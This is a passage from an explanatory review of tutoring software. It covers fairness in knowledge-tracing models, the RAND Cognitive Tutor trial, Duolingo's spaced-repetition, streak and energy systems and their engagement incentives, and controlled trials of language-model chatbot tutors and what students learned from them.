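| DKVMN | 0.757 | −0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | −0.018 |
| AKT | 0.807 | −0.023 |

"Poorer" here means eligible for free school meals or related funding. AKT, the most accurate model, was also the most unequal. Unlike the others, it estimates the difficulty of each question. When Dang and colleagues removed that feature, both the extra accuracy and the extra inequality disappeared.

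AKT raised the overall AUC by at least 0.042 and widened the gap between poorer pupils and others by only 0.005, so its predictions for poorer pupils probably improved too, though by less than those for other pupils. The paper's conclusion that "disadvantaged subgroups pay part of the bill" for the better model therefore overstates the harm to them.

Dang and colleagues also tried two standard remedies. One weights the training examples to balance the groups and their results, and the other trains the model to discard information that reveals a pupil's group. Neither reduced the gap on Eedi, perhaps because its cause lies in the data. On one skill, the disparity under AKT was more than five times the overall figure. The audit left out most pupils because 71% had no record of family income. The researchers don't claim that pupils were harmed, because they tested predictions of answers, not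 the decisions a tutor makes with those predictions.

### The Cognitive Tutor Algebra trial

Fair estimates would be of little use if the tutor didn't improve learning. Between 2007 and 2010, the research organisation RAND ran a trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra in almost 150 middle and high schools across seven American states. It paired similar schools and randomly chose one in each pair to use the program, while the other kept its usual algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with a different group of students each year. Pane and colleagues published the results in 2014.

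The next table covers high schools. The effects on scores come from *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), a review by the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse. The other figures come from *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018), an analysis of the software's logs at 18 high schools with fairly complete records.

| High-school result | First year | Second year |
|---|---:|---:|
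| Effect on algebra scores, in standard deviations | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| p-value | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Median hours on the software | 33 | 24 |
| Median problems attempted | 309 | 228 |
| Sections ending in mastery | 85% | 81% |
| Sections ending because the problems ran out | 13% | 15% |
| Sections ending because a teacher moved the student | 0.8% | 2.1% |

The second-year gain in high schools is equivalent to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*. In middle schools, the tutor had no clear effect in the first year. In the second, its estimated effect was about as large as in high schools but not statistically significant, perhaps because there were fewer students.

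Teachers may have needed a year to learn how to use the program. But the better results came when students used the software less and mastered a smaller share of the sections they worked on, so the gain is weak evidence for the mastery rule itself. The program was also a whole course, with three days a week meant for classroom activities and two for the software, and the trial could not separate the software's effect from that of the classroom activities.

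The second-year result is also statistically weak. Its p-value was 0.04, but the What Works Clearinghouse required a value below 0.025 because the trial produced two high-school results. In May 2026, the Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* gave the high-school trial its top rating for research design but still counted neither year's effect as significant.

Averages also hide differences between questions. Sales, Prihar and colleagues found in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems* that first-year high-school students in the program did worse on some questions about manipulating algebraic expressions. In the second year those losses largely disappeared, and students did better on some questions about graphs.

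Evidence from other studies is mixed but mostly favourable. The 2016 review found an average gain of 4 percentile points across five studies of algebra scores. Only one study, which Carnegie Learning published, showed a clearly significant gain, and it tested an early version that Pittsburgh schools used in 1993–94. In a trial of the company's geometry course in eight Baltimore County schools, students scored about 8 percentile points lower than those in ordinary classes.

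Sales and colleagues also describe a trial at 45 schools in Maine, in which ASSISTments, a free homework platform with hints and mastery exercises, raised seventh-grade mathematics scores by 0.18 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.12. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 studies with 4,597 students. The effects were generally positive, but weaker when the comparison group used tutoring software without the intelligent features. Some of the benefit may therefore come from things a simpler program can also provide, such as regular practice and immediate feedback.

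### Students who exploit hints

A student who wants to finish quickly can ask for hints until the program shows the answer. MATHia partly guards against this by counting an answer as correct only if it is the student's first attempt and they haven't asked for a hint. Copying an answer from a hint therefore lowers the program's estimate of the student's mastery.

The tutor in the RAND trial also moved students on if they used up all the problems in a section without mastering it. A student could therefore reach the next section by clicking through enough hints, even if the tutor's estimate of their mastery stayed low. These promotions ended 13% of sections in the first year and 15% in the second, but they include students who tried hard and still failed, so the figures don't measure how many exploited the hints.

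The guard against copying also penalises students who use hints honestly. In the earlier example, a student who has answered two questions correctly has an estimate of 0.93. If they ask for a hint on the third to check their method, the estimate drops to 0.68, and they need two more correct answers to pass. Students who notice this may avoid hints that would have helped them learn.

In earlier work that Israni and colleagues summarise, students who needed either a lot of assistance or very little gained less from the program than those in between. Some students who used a lot of help may have been copying answers, but others were probably lost, and some who used little may already have known the material. Simply restricting hints would make things worse for the students who were lost.

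### Practice without mastery

In a 2013 paper, Joseph Beck and Yue Gong used the term "wheel-spinning" for failing to master a skill despite repeated practice. Bayesian knowledge tracing handles this badly because it assumes the same chance of learning at every exercise. With the parameters in the earlier example, only about 3% of students should still lack the skill after 20 exercises. If the true chance of learning is 0.05 per exercise, the share is 25%.

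A student who still gets most answers wrong after 20 exercises may have a problem the tutor doesn't model, such as a gap in an earlier skill, and more exercises of the same kind may not help. If the tutor requires three correct answers in a row, a student who never learns the skill and guesses correctly a fifth of the time would need 155 exercises on average to get them, and the tutor would then mark the skill as mastered because of lucky guesses.

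Limiting the number of exercises stops wasted practice but can leave the student without the skill. Teachers using the Cognitive Tutor could also move students to another section themselves. In the three states with the most such moves, about 40% came after at least three-quarters of the class had finished the section, so some teachers were probably helping stragglers catch up. Others moved whole classes together or skipped particular sections.

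Israni and colleagues estimate that moving students out of a section before they had mastered it lowered their test scores, though the effect varied widely between classrooms. The comparison was not randomised, but they found the result fairly robust to unmeasured factors. Whether a student was moved depended little on the individual student. Differences between schools accounted for 30% of the variation in the first year and 43% in the second, compared with 3% and 1% for differences between students in the same class.

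A human tutor can find out why a student is stuck and explain the idea differently. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial (RCT) of Saga Technology* describes a programme in which ninth-grade students alternated daily between a human tutor and ALEKS, an adaptive learning platform. The programme raised their scores on the district mathematics test by 0.19 standard deviations. The result supports combining the two, but doesn't show how much the human tutors contributed or whether they helped students who were stuck.

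### Letting students see and challenge the estimate

An open learner model shows students the tutor's estimates of them, for example as a bar for each skill. Some designs also let students dispute an estimate. Disputes could expose errors that the tutor can't detect, because a student knows whether they misread the question, pressed the wrong key or never understood the topic.

A challenge makes little difference to a single mistake. In the earlier example, a student who mistypes the first answer needs three correct answers to pass, as many as if the tutor had deleted the mistake. A student who mistypes an answer after two correct ones needs two more correct answers instead of one. Challenges are more useful when the same problem keeps causing mistakes. If a student reports that the wording is the problem, the tutor can offer the same mathematics in simpler language and check whether the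 answers improve.

Estimates that other people see can also affect students. Carnegie Learning advertises reports that show students' skills day to day, forecast how far each student will get by the end of the year, and give administrators a summary. A teacher who sees a low forecast might give the student easier work, and a student who doesn't know about the forecast can't object to it.

The tutor could also ask for the student's view when its estimate is uncertain. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models on Eedi's data that withhold about a fifth of their predictions, the ones they are least certain about. The models withheld a similar share for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender (19% to 22%). The share was higher for older pupils, at 22–29% in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Teachers of older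 classes would therefore have more cases to decide.

Showing students an estimate of what they know doesn't by itself make it more accurate, and students can be wrong about what they know. A confident student might persuade the tutor to skip a topic they haven't learned, while one who lacks confidence might accept an estimate that is too low. Students appear to have learned less when teachers overrode the Cognitive Tutor and let them skip ahead. This evidence is indirect, because a teacher trying to keep a class together has different aims from a student correcting an error. But it suggests that when a student disputes an estimate, the tutor should ask a few new questions, preferably in a different form, before moving the student on.

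## Duolingo and the pull between learning and daily use

Duolingo, an app that teaches languages in lessons of a few minutes, used to show students its estimate of what they remembered. Each completed skill had a strength meter, which lost bars as the program predicted that the student was forgetting the words. Students twice complained that the meters were wrong, and each time the company changed the model behind the meters.

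The app is a tutor with the incentives of a free mobile puzzle, although most of its income comes from subscriptions.

### Predicting when someone will forget a word

Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, describe half-life regression, the method they developed at Duolingo to estimate memory. It assumes that the chance of recalling a word falls steadily after practice:

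p = 2^(−time / half-life)

The half-life is the time it takes the chance of recall to drop to 50%. A word with a half-life of four days has a 71% chance of recall after two days and a 25% chance after eight.

Duolingo's original method came from a flashcard system that Sebastian Leitner published in the 1970s. It doubled a word's half-life after each correct answer and halved it after each wrong one, so three right and one wrong gave 2^(3 − 1) = 4 days. Half-life regression replaces these fixed steps with weights learned from students' records:

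half-life = 2^(weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …)

The features include how often the student has seen the word, and how often they got it right or wrong. The first version also had a feature for each word. In German, "Baby" had a weight of 0.87 and "war" ("was") had −1.10, so the program gave "Baby" a half-life almost four times as long as that of "war" for the same practice record.

Settles and Meeder tested the method on 12.9 million practice records. Its predictions were off by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the Leitner method. Students recalled about 86% of words, though, so always predicting perfect recall would have been off by only about 0.14. The new method was no better than the Leitner method at picking out the words a student was likely to forget. Its AUC was 0.538 and the Leitner method's was 0.542, where guessing would score 0.5.

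### Better meters and less practice

Duolingo then ran two A/B tests. The first involved just under a million students for six weeks, and the second, several months later, involved 3.3 million for two weeks. The table shows the change in the share of students who did an activity one day and did it again the next.

| Change tested | Any activity | New lessons | Practice of old material |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
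| Half-life regression instead of Leitner | +0.3% | +0.3% | −7.3% |
| Half-life regression without word features instead of with them | +12.0% | +1.7% | +9.5% |

In the first test, only the drop in practice was statistically significant. Duolingo adopted the new method anyway. Many students had said they practised just to keep their meters full, and those in the test group liked the new meters. But other students later noticed that certain words faded quickly no matter how often they practised them. The program had learned exaggerated weights for those words, and removing the word features produced the gains in the second test.

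According to the paper's abstract, half-life regression raised daily engagement by 12%. That figure comes from a comparison of two versions of the method, and the direct comparison with the old system found almost no change in overall activity. Neither test measured whether students remembered more, so it is unclear whether the fall in practice hurt their learning. It could have if they stopped reviewing words they were about to forget, but not if they only skipped words they already knew.

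### Birdbrain and the problem of measuring learning

In 2020, Duolingo launched Birdbrain, which predicts whether a learner will get an exercise right and helps choose the next lesson. Three of its developers explain it in IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*. The first version used the logistic formula for the learner's ability and the exercise's difficulty. It updated both numbers after each exercise, much as Elo updates both players' ratings after a chess game.

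Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's co-founder and chief executive, gave VentureBeat the example of a sentence that a learner has a 93% chance of getting right. If K is 0.4 for both the learner's ability and the exercise's difficulty, a wrong answer lowers ability by 0.37 and raises difficulty by 0.37, which cuts the predicted chance of success on a second try to 86%. A right answer changes each by only 0.03.

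This version used results only from finished lessons, and learners abandoned about a fifth of the lessons they started. The developers suspected that many quit when they reached difficult material. If so, Birdbrain was missing some of these learners' worst results and may have overestimated their ability. The second version, which fully replaced the first in May 2022, receives results during the lesson. It also describes each learner with 40 numbers instead of one, so it can reflect that someone is good at the past tense but struggles with the future tense.

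Birdbrain's developers say Duolingo often had to trade off learning against engagement before they built the system. In controlled tests, they found that each version of Birdbrain increased both. They measured engagement by time spent on tasks in the app and learning by how quickly people advanced to harder material, but their article gives no figures for either.

This measure of learning depends partly on engagement, because someone who spends more time in the app will usually advance faster, even if each minute teaches them no more than before. A program that chose easier exercises could also speed people through a course. On a related problem, Duolingo researchers Portnoff, Gustafson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale* that answers to ordinary exercises can't adequately measure achievement, because learners choose what to study and how much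 to review. They developed two ways of inserting test questions into the app.

Duolingo also tried labelling some exercises as hard. It reports in a blog post that learners then studied longer and were more likely to return the next day and to sign up for a trial of the paid version. One learner felt less bad about mistakes after a warning, and proud of getting a hard exercise right. This is further evidence that telling people about difficulty needn't discourage them, although these results again measure use and sales.

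### Reminders and streaks

Duolingo sends daily reminders to practise. The company says it used to pick them at random from a pool of prewritten messages, but now chooses them with a bandit algorithm, a program that tries different options and gradually favours those with the best results. A message counts as successful if the person completes a lesson after receiving it.

The company first analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days, comparing each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. It did this because people with long streaks often complete a lesson whatever message they get, which makes raw success rates misleading. Suppose 70% of them complete a lesson after a message about their streak and 69% after other messages, while 12% of beginners complete one after a particular message and 8% after others. The streak message has the higher success rate but adds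 only one percentage point, while the beginners' message adds four.

New messages worked better than familiar ones, so the algorithm lowers the score of any message the person has seen recently. The score recovers over time according to the same forgetting curve that Duolingo uses for vocabulary. Within weeks of introducing the algorithm, the company found that more learners were completing lessons more often. It also found that the algorithm was especially good at bringing back new learners, tens of thousands of whom returned. According to Normcore Tech, the experiment's measures included the total number of lessons completed and the share of users who returned after a given number of days. Neither measure accounts for how difficult the lessons were.

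A Duolingo streak is the number of days in a row a person has completed a lesson. Duolingo also places learners in leagues, where they compete for points. Jorge Mazal, who worked on these features, reports in *How Duolingo reignited user growth* (Lenny's Newsletter) that leaderboards, reminders, streaks and other changes helped the number of daily users grow 4.5-fold in four years. This figure measures the company's overall growth, so it doesn't show how much the streak contributed.

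In June 2026, Duolingo let people restore their longest-ever streak by completing three lessons. According to its *Shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026), 15.4 million did, including nearly 8 million who had no active streak. Someone who had stopped for a year after a 500-day streak could get it back in an afternoon. Von Ahn later said that people who restored their streaks were staying longer than typical returning users, but anyone who had built a long streak and wanted it back was probably more committed to begin with.

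### From hearts to energy

Until 2025, free users had five hearts and lost one for each mistake. Duolingo argued that this discouraged beginners, who were twice as likely to run out of hearts mid-lesson. It began replacing hearts with energy. According to Android Authority, free users get 25 energy points and spend them on every exercise, even if they make no mistakes. They recover some points by getting several answers right in a row, and can get more by watching ads, doing practice lessons or spending the app's virtual gems. Subscribers to the main paid plan avoid the limit.

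The change helps some learners and hurts others. If each exercise uses one point of energy and there are no refills, someone who gets 70% of answers right can do 25 exercises, up from an average of about 17 before losing five hearts. Someone who gets 95% right can also do 25, down from about 100. The two systems are equally strict for someone who gets 80% right. Refills for consecutive correct answers restore some of accurate learners' advantage, but they also reward choosing easy material. Nuclear Monster's *Duolingo Switches from Hearts to Energy; Adds Chess* (2025) quotes a report in The Verge that the size of these refills is random, like a slot machine's payouts.

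This may explain why users and the company describe the effect so differently. A Duolingo engineer told The Verge that people were completing more lessons under the new system, while the petition *Duolingo: Hearts, Not Energy* says it can limit people to as few as two lessons a day. The average can rise even if careful learners, who could once continue almost indefinitely, now have to stop.

In Webull's *Duolingo (DUOL) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), managers reported more daily users, more revenue and more time spent in the app. They compared energy with hearts, not with unlimited practice. In August 2026, von Ahn said that one-month free trials were increasing daily use partly because the company turns off energy and advertisements during them and "the experience just gets better", according to The Motley Fool's *Duolingo (DUOL) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). So energy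 may bring people back more often than hearts did but less often than no limit would, and its clearest purpose is to sell subscriptions.

### Whether time in the app brings learning

Settles and Meeder cite a 2012 report by Vesselinov and Grego, which estimated that 34 hours of Duolingo was equivalent to a university semester of Spanish. The app has changed a lot since then, and an estimate of equivalent hours is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to the app or a class.

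Sudina and Plonsky tested 287 people learning Spanish or French before and after six months of using Duolingo as they liked. People who spent more minutes in the app tended to improve more in written language, but not in spoken. The written result is encouraging, though keener students may have both used the app more and studied more elsewhere. All the participants used Duolingo, so the study can't show how they would have done with another method.

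The weak result for speaking matches the company's assessment. In its letter for the first quarter of 2026, Duolingo (2026) called speaking practice "historically the biggest gap for learners". Its main remedy is Video Call, which lets learners practise conversation with an AI character. Von Ahn said on the earnings call that company research shows people who use the feature get better at conversation, but he gave no figures there. Each conversation originally cost about $0.30, so the company offered Video Call only in its most expensive plan. The cost has since fallen below $0.01.

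Most public evidence that use and learning directly conflict comes from Duolingo's staff. Birdbrain's developers reported frequent trade-offs in earlier work. In *Lessons From The Green Owl*, an employee of four years writes that Duolingo almost never launches a change that "boosts engagement but hurts learning". This is reassuring about the company's intentions, but suggests that such changes do appear in its tests. Neither account gives results for such a change. The closest published case is the test of half-life regression, in which a more accurate model of memory led to less practice.

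### The case for building a habit first

Duolingo's main defence is that people can't learn from an app they have quit. It measures loyalty by the share of current users who return the next day, where a current user is someone who was also active in the previous week. The share reached 84% in 2026. If everyone had the same daily chance of returning, the average unbroken run of use would be 1 / (1 − 0.84) = 6.25 days. Harder lessons that lowered the rate to 80% would shorten the average run to five days, so they would have to teach 25% more per day for users to learn as much in total.

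Regular practice also helps people learn. In nineteenth-century experiments on himself, Hermann Ebbinghaus remembered sequences of syllables about as well with half as many repetitions when he spread them over three days instead of one. A reminder that turns one long weekly session into several short ones could therefore improve learning without adding study time.

Critics reply that the streak rewards daily use, however little a person does. Five minutes a day for a year is about 30 hours, less than the 34 that Vesselinov and Grego equated with one semester. One reader who commented on the IEEE Spectrum article had used Duolingo for more than 2,000 days and disliked its game features, but still did five minutes a day to keep the streak. Another commenter reached 365 days, then cancelled a paid subscription after finding that they had stopped learning new concepts and were only responding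 to the game.

The two comments show that a person can count as a perfectly retained user without making much progress, though they can't show how common this is. By the same arithmetic the company uses in its defence, if easier lessons raised the return rate from 80% to 84% but taught less than 80% as much per day, people would use the app for longer but learn less overall. In an interview with Delphina, Duolingo's first learning scientist said that improving long-term learning often requires signals other than short-term accuracy or engagement.

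### Growth, revenue and teaching in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, von Ahn told shareholders that the company would invest more in teaching and put user growth ahead of revenue when choosing which tested changes to launch. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q3 2025* (2025) explains that the three goals pay off at different speeds. A new subscription prompt earns money immediately, adding users takes longer to bring in revenue, and improving teaching takes longest because it first has to attract more users.

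In February, von Ahn was more candid, writing in Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) that the company had increased income per user mainly by adding "small amounts of friction", such as more advertisements and subscription prompts. He believed this was partly why user growth had slowed. The company would give up more than $50 million in sales by reducing friction, teach more speaking and advanced material, and aim for 100 million daily users in 2028. It didn't promise to remove energy, and in August it was testing a cheaper subscription that doubled the energy allowance but still showed advertisements.

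Growth in daily users recovered from 23% in the second quarter of 2026 to 29% in the third, according to Sanders's *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). The number of daily users reached 64.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). Duolingo is also ending its most expensive plan and extending Video Call to everyone on its main paid plan, which gives many more learners access to conversation practice.

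But the company's published targets are still mostly about use. In its August letter, it reports the return rate and the number of daily users and says the app is teaching better than ever, but gives no figure for learning. Staff will share a bonus if daily users grow by at least 25% in the fourth quarter, and Duolingo has set aside $11.4 million towards it. Several groups of shareholders have sued, alleging that the company misled them about user growth.

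Duolingo is in a better position than almost anyone to test its claim about teaching. According to the employee's account, lowering a character's voice by 5% in one test raised older users' accuracy on listening exercises by 0.3%. A company that can detect an effect that small could switch off streaks or energy for a random group of users. Six months later, it could invite people from that group and from a group that kept the features, including those who had quit, to take a speaking test.

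## Chatbot tutors in controlled trials

Several research teams have given students a tutor built on a language model, taken it away, and tested what the students could do alone. Duolingo's published figures don't include this kind of test. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review, counted 52 studies of AI in education that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in its previous edition eight months earlier.

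A chatbot tutor can respond to anything a student types. If a student writes that 3/4 is smaller than 3/5 because 4 is smaller than 5, a mastery tutor records a wrong answer and offers a hint its developers wrote in advance. A chatbot can point out that the student compared the bottom numbers as if they were whole numbers, and ask whether a quarter of a pizza is bigger than a fifth.

Chatbot tutors often lack the mastery tutor's running estimate of what the student knows. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. For each conversation, the model received the question, the student's wrong answer and notes on the likely misconception, but nothing about earlier sessions. It could therefore respond well to a mistake without any record that the student had made the same one four times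 before. A chatbot's assessment of a student is also hard to check, whereas developers can test a knowledge-tracing model by comparing its predictions with the student's next answers.

### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) compared two chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4. One resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The other had safeguards in its instructions, which included the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer.

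Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, each class used either one of the chatbots or only books and notes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the effects behind these scores after adjusting for students' previous grades.

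| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth, or 0.2 standard deviations. The tutor with safeguards more than doubled practice scores and avoided nearly all of the exam loss, but it didn't raise exam scores. The margin of error on its exam result runs from about 3 points below the group with books to about 2 points above it, so its students learned little or nothing more than that group.

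Students with the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had done worse on the exam or learned less. Those with the safeguarded chatbot thought it had helped them do significantly better, but their scores were about the same as those of the group with only books and notes.

The ordinary chatbot could have done harm by teaching students mistakes or by doing their work. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. They still blame the loss mainly on students using the chatbot as a "crutch", and their figures give this some support. On practice problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated loss on the matching exam question was 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the total. But that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, so errors may have mattered more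 than the paper suggests. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two safeguards, having the right answers and withholding them from students, because the same chatbot had both.

### When ordinary ChatGPT helped

An unrestricted chatbot doesn't always do harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test, and a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without help.

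Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher on the second (0.21). The first result may be somewhat inflated, because more of these students broke the rules during the test. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but the gain there has a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

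The chat logs suggest that access helped because most students who used the AI worked with it instead of having it do the work. Of these users, 61% only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 27% also had it do some of the writing, and 9% just had it do the work. In the first session, this last group submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without access, but a week later their unaided essays were slightly worse than those of the students without access. The group had only about seven people, and they chose how to use the chatbot, so they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

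The assignment probably mattered too. A student can copy the answer to a maths problem in seconds and be done. The undergraduates had a fixed period to fill and knew a test was coming, and those with access to AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also judged AI's effect on them more accurately than the Turkish students did. Their estimates of how much it had changed their test scores were close to the measured effect, whereas students without access overestimated how much it would have helped them.

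### A tutor built for one physics lesson

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot with good classroom teaching. The 194 students in a Harvard physics course studied one topic at home with a GPT-4 tutor and another in a class built around activities and discussion. Half used the chatbot in the first week and the other half in the second.

The researchers gave the chatbot step-by-step answers so that it did not have to solve the problems itself. The platform led students through each part in order, because the model had not done this reliably from written instructions. The median score on a test after the lesson was 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated.

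Kestin and colleagues reported that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. They subtracted the median score of both groups before the lessons, 2.75, from each group's median afterwards, which gave gains of 1.75 with the tutor and 0.75 in class. The version published in Scientific Reports, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), kept this comparison. A re-analysis of the data, also called *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), compared each student's score with their own earlier score and found median gains of 1.58 and 1.21, a difference of about 30%. It also found that only 63% of the students had results for both kinds of lesson, and that the tutor's advantage was slightly smaller among them.

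Students who used the tutor still did better in every version of the analysis. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the chatbot, since students at home could also work at their own pace and watch videos made for the lesson. The test came right after the lesson, so it didn't measure what they remembered later.

### Language models behind human tutors

A language model can also advise a human tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a button that suggests replies when a student makes a mistake in an online maths lesson. The tutor can edit a suggestion, ask for another or ignore them all. They gave the button to 388 randomly chosen tutors and compared them with 395 others over seven weeks. The tutors taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a southern US school district, most of them from poorer families.

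Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. Among pupils of the lower-rated tutors, the gain was up to 9 points. This is a fair return on about $20 per tutor a year, especially as tutors clicked on the tool only about once per session.

Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by a standardised test at the end of the year. But pupils got whichever tutor was free, so most could not be classed as either having or lacking the tool, and the researchers used the lesson tests instead. They estimate that a full year with the tool might raise the standardised score by 0.024 standard deviations, which is much less impressive than a 4-point gain on a lesson test.

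In the LearnLM trial, the model wrote to students directly, but one of 17 human tutors checked each message first. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools, who used the mathematics platform Eedi. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint, a human tutor or LearnLM with a human supervisor.

| Result after help | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
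|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrected the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any follow-up question right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The supervisors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. On the next topic, students who had worked with LearnLM did 5.5 points better than those with a human tutor, but the plausible range is −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM may have been no better. The trial also doesn't show how LearnLM would do unsupervised. Supervisors most often edited messages because the model kept asking probing questions after students had understood or lost patience, which an unsupervised version would have continued to do.

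### Choosing the next problem

In the trials so far, a chatbot helped students with whatever problem they were working on. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a system that also chooses how hard the next problem will be. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course. They all had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made a real effort. Half the students worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program picked each problem for the other half from four levels of difficulty.

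The Taipei system estimates three numbers for each student and module: starting level, learning speed and the highest level the student is likely to reach. A language model uses the student's attempts and conversations to estimate how many attempts were serious and whether the student was trying to understand or just asking for the answer. Beginners' code almost never runs on the first attempt, often because of a missing bracket, so Bayesian knowledge tracing, which counts only right and wrong first answers, would have shown little or no learning.

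The program keeps many guesses about the three numbers and gives more weight to those that better predict the student's behaviour. Suppose two guesses are equally likely at first. One implies an 80% chance that the student will solve a problem within two serious attempts, and the other a 40% chance. If the student succeeds, the weights become 67% and 33%. The program then simulates many possible sequences of future problems, finds the one that should lead to the best performance, and assigns its first problem. It repeats this process after each problem.

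The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled, excluding those who dropped out or cheated and some others. On a written exam taken without devices, students with chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

Chung and colleagues say that an effect of 0.15 is equivalent to as much as six to nine months of schooling. That conversion is based on how much students typically improve in a year on broad tests of skill. Beginners can improve much faster on a test of introductory Python, so the comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is. The gain is still more convincing than most in this field because the course lasted for months, the exam allowed no help, and both groups had the chatbot.

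Both groups also completed about the same number of problems. Students whose problems were chosen by the system spent longer on them, made more attempts and had better conversations with the chatbot. This probably explains much of the gain, though keener students would do all of these things anyway. The trial did not show whether the language model's reading of the student was necessary, because it compared the system with a fixed order of problems. A simpler program that chose problems by counting attempts might have done as well. GPT-4o drafted the problems and Anthropic's Claude corrected faulty ones before teaching assistants checked them.

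Medly, a British tutor for science exams, also adjusts difficulty as students work. In a trial reported in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026), students aged about 13 to 15 used it for roughly half an hour a week for four weeks, while others revised the same topic in their own way. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the 929 students who started didn't take the final test, and more of these were in the comparison group. The trial tested the whole product, so it can't isolate the effect of adjusting difficulty. The paper describes the technology only as "multiple layers of large language models".

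### Tutors that students ignored or leaned on

Gains tend to shrink when a chatbot becomes an optional part of ordinary schooling. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen pupils spent their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a practice platform. Its chatbot, Khanmigo, was set to coach them without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier studies found for Khan Academy without a chatbot.

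Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question. A tutor that waits for questions depends on pupils knowing what to ask, and pupils in remedial maths are often the least able to say what they don't understand. The Taipei program avoided this difficulty because it could give a student a better-suited problem without being asked.

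A chatbot tutor seems to have lowered grades and participation at a large American public university. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students there in the autumn of 2025. Randomly chosen instructors added a GPT-4o tutor to their course websites and selected the materials it could draw on. Final grades in their sections were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in other sections of the same course, and participation in online activities, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as the others.

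This is a large loss, but there are reasons to doubt its size. The researchers assigned the 30 instructors to groups, rather than assigning the 2,379 students individually, so a few strict markers in one group could have changed the result. Across all courses the loss was 0.29, with a p-value above 0.05. Course grades may also include marks for participation, so lower participation could reduce grades even if students learned just as much. But the drop in participation is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with how students used the chatbot. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on their own work.

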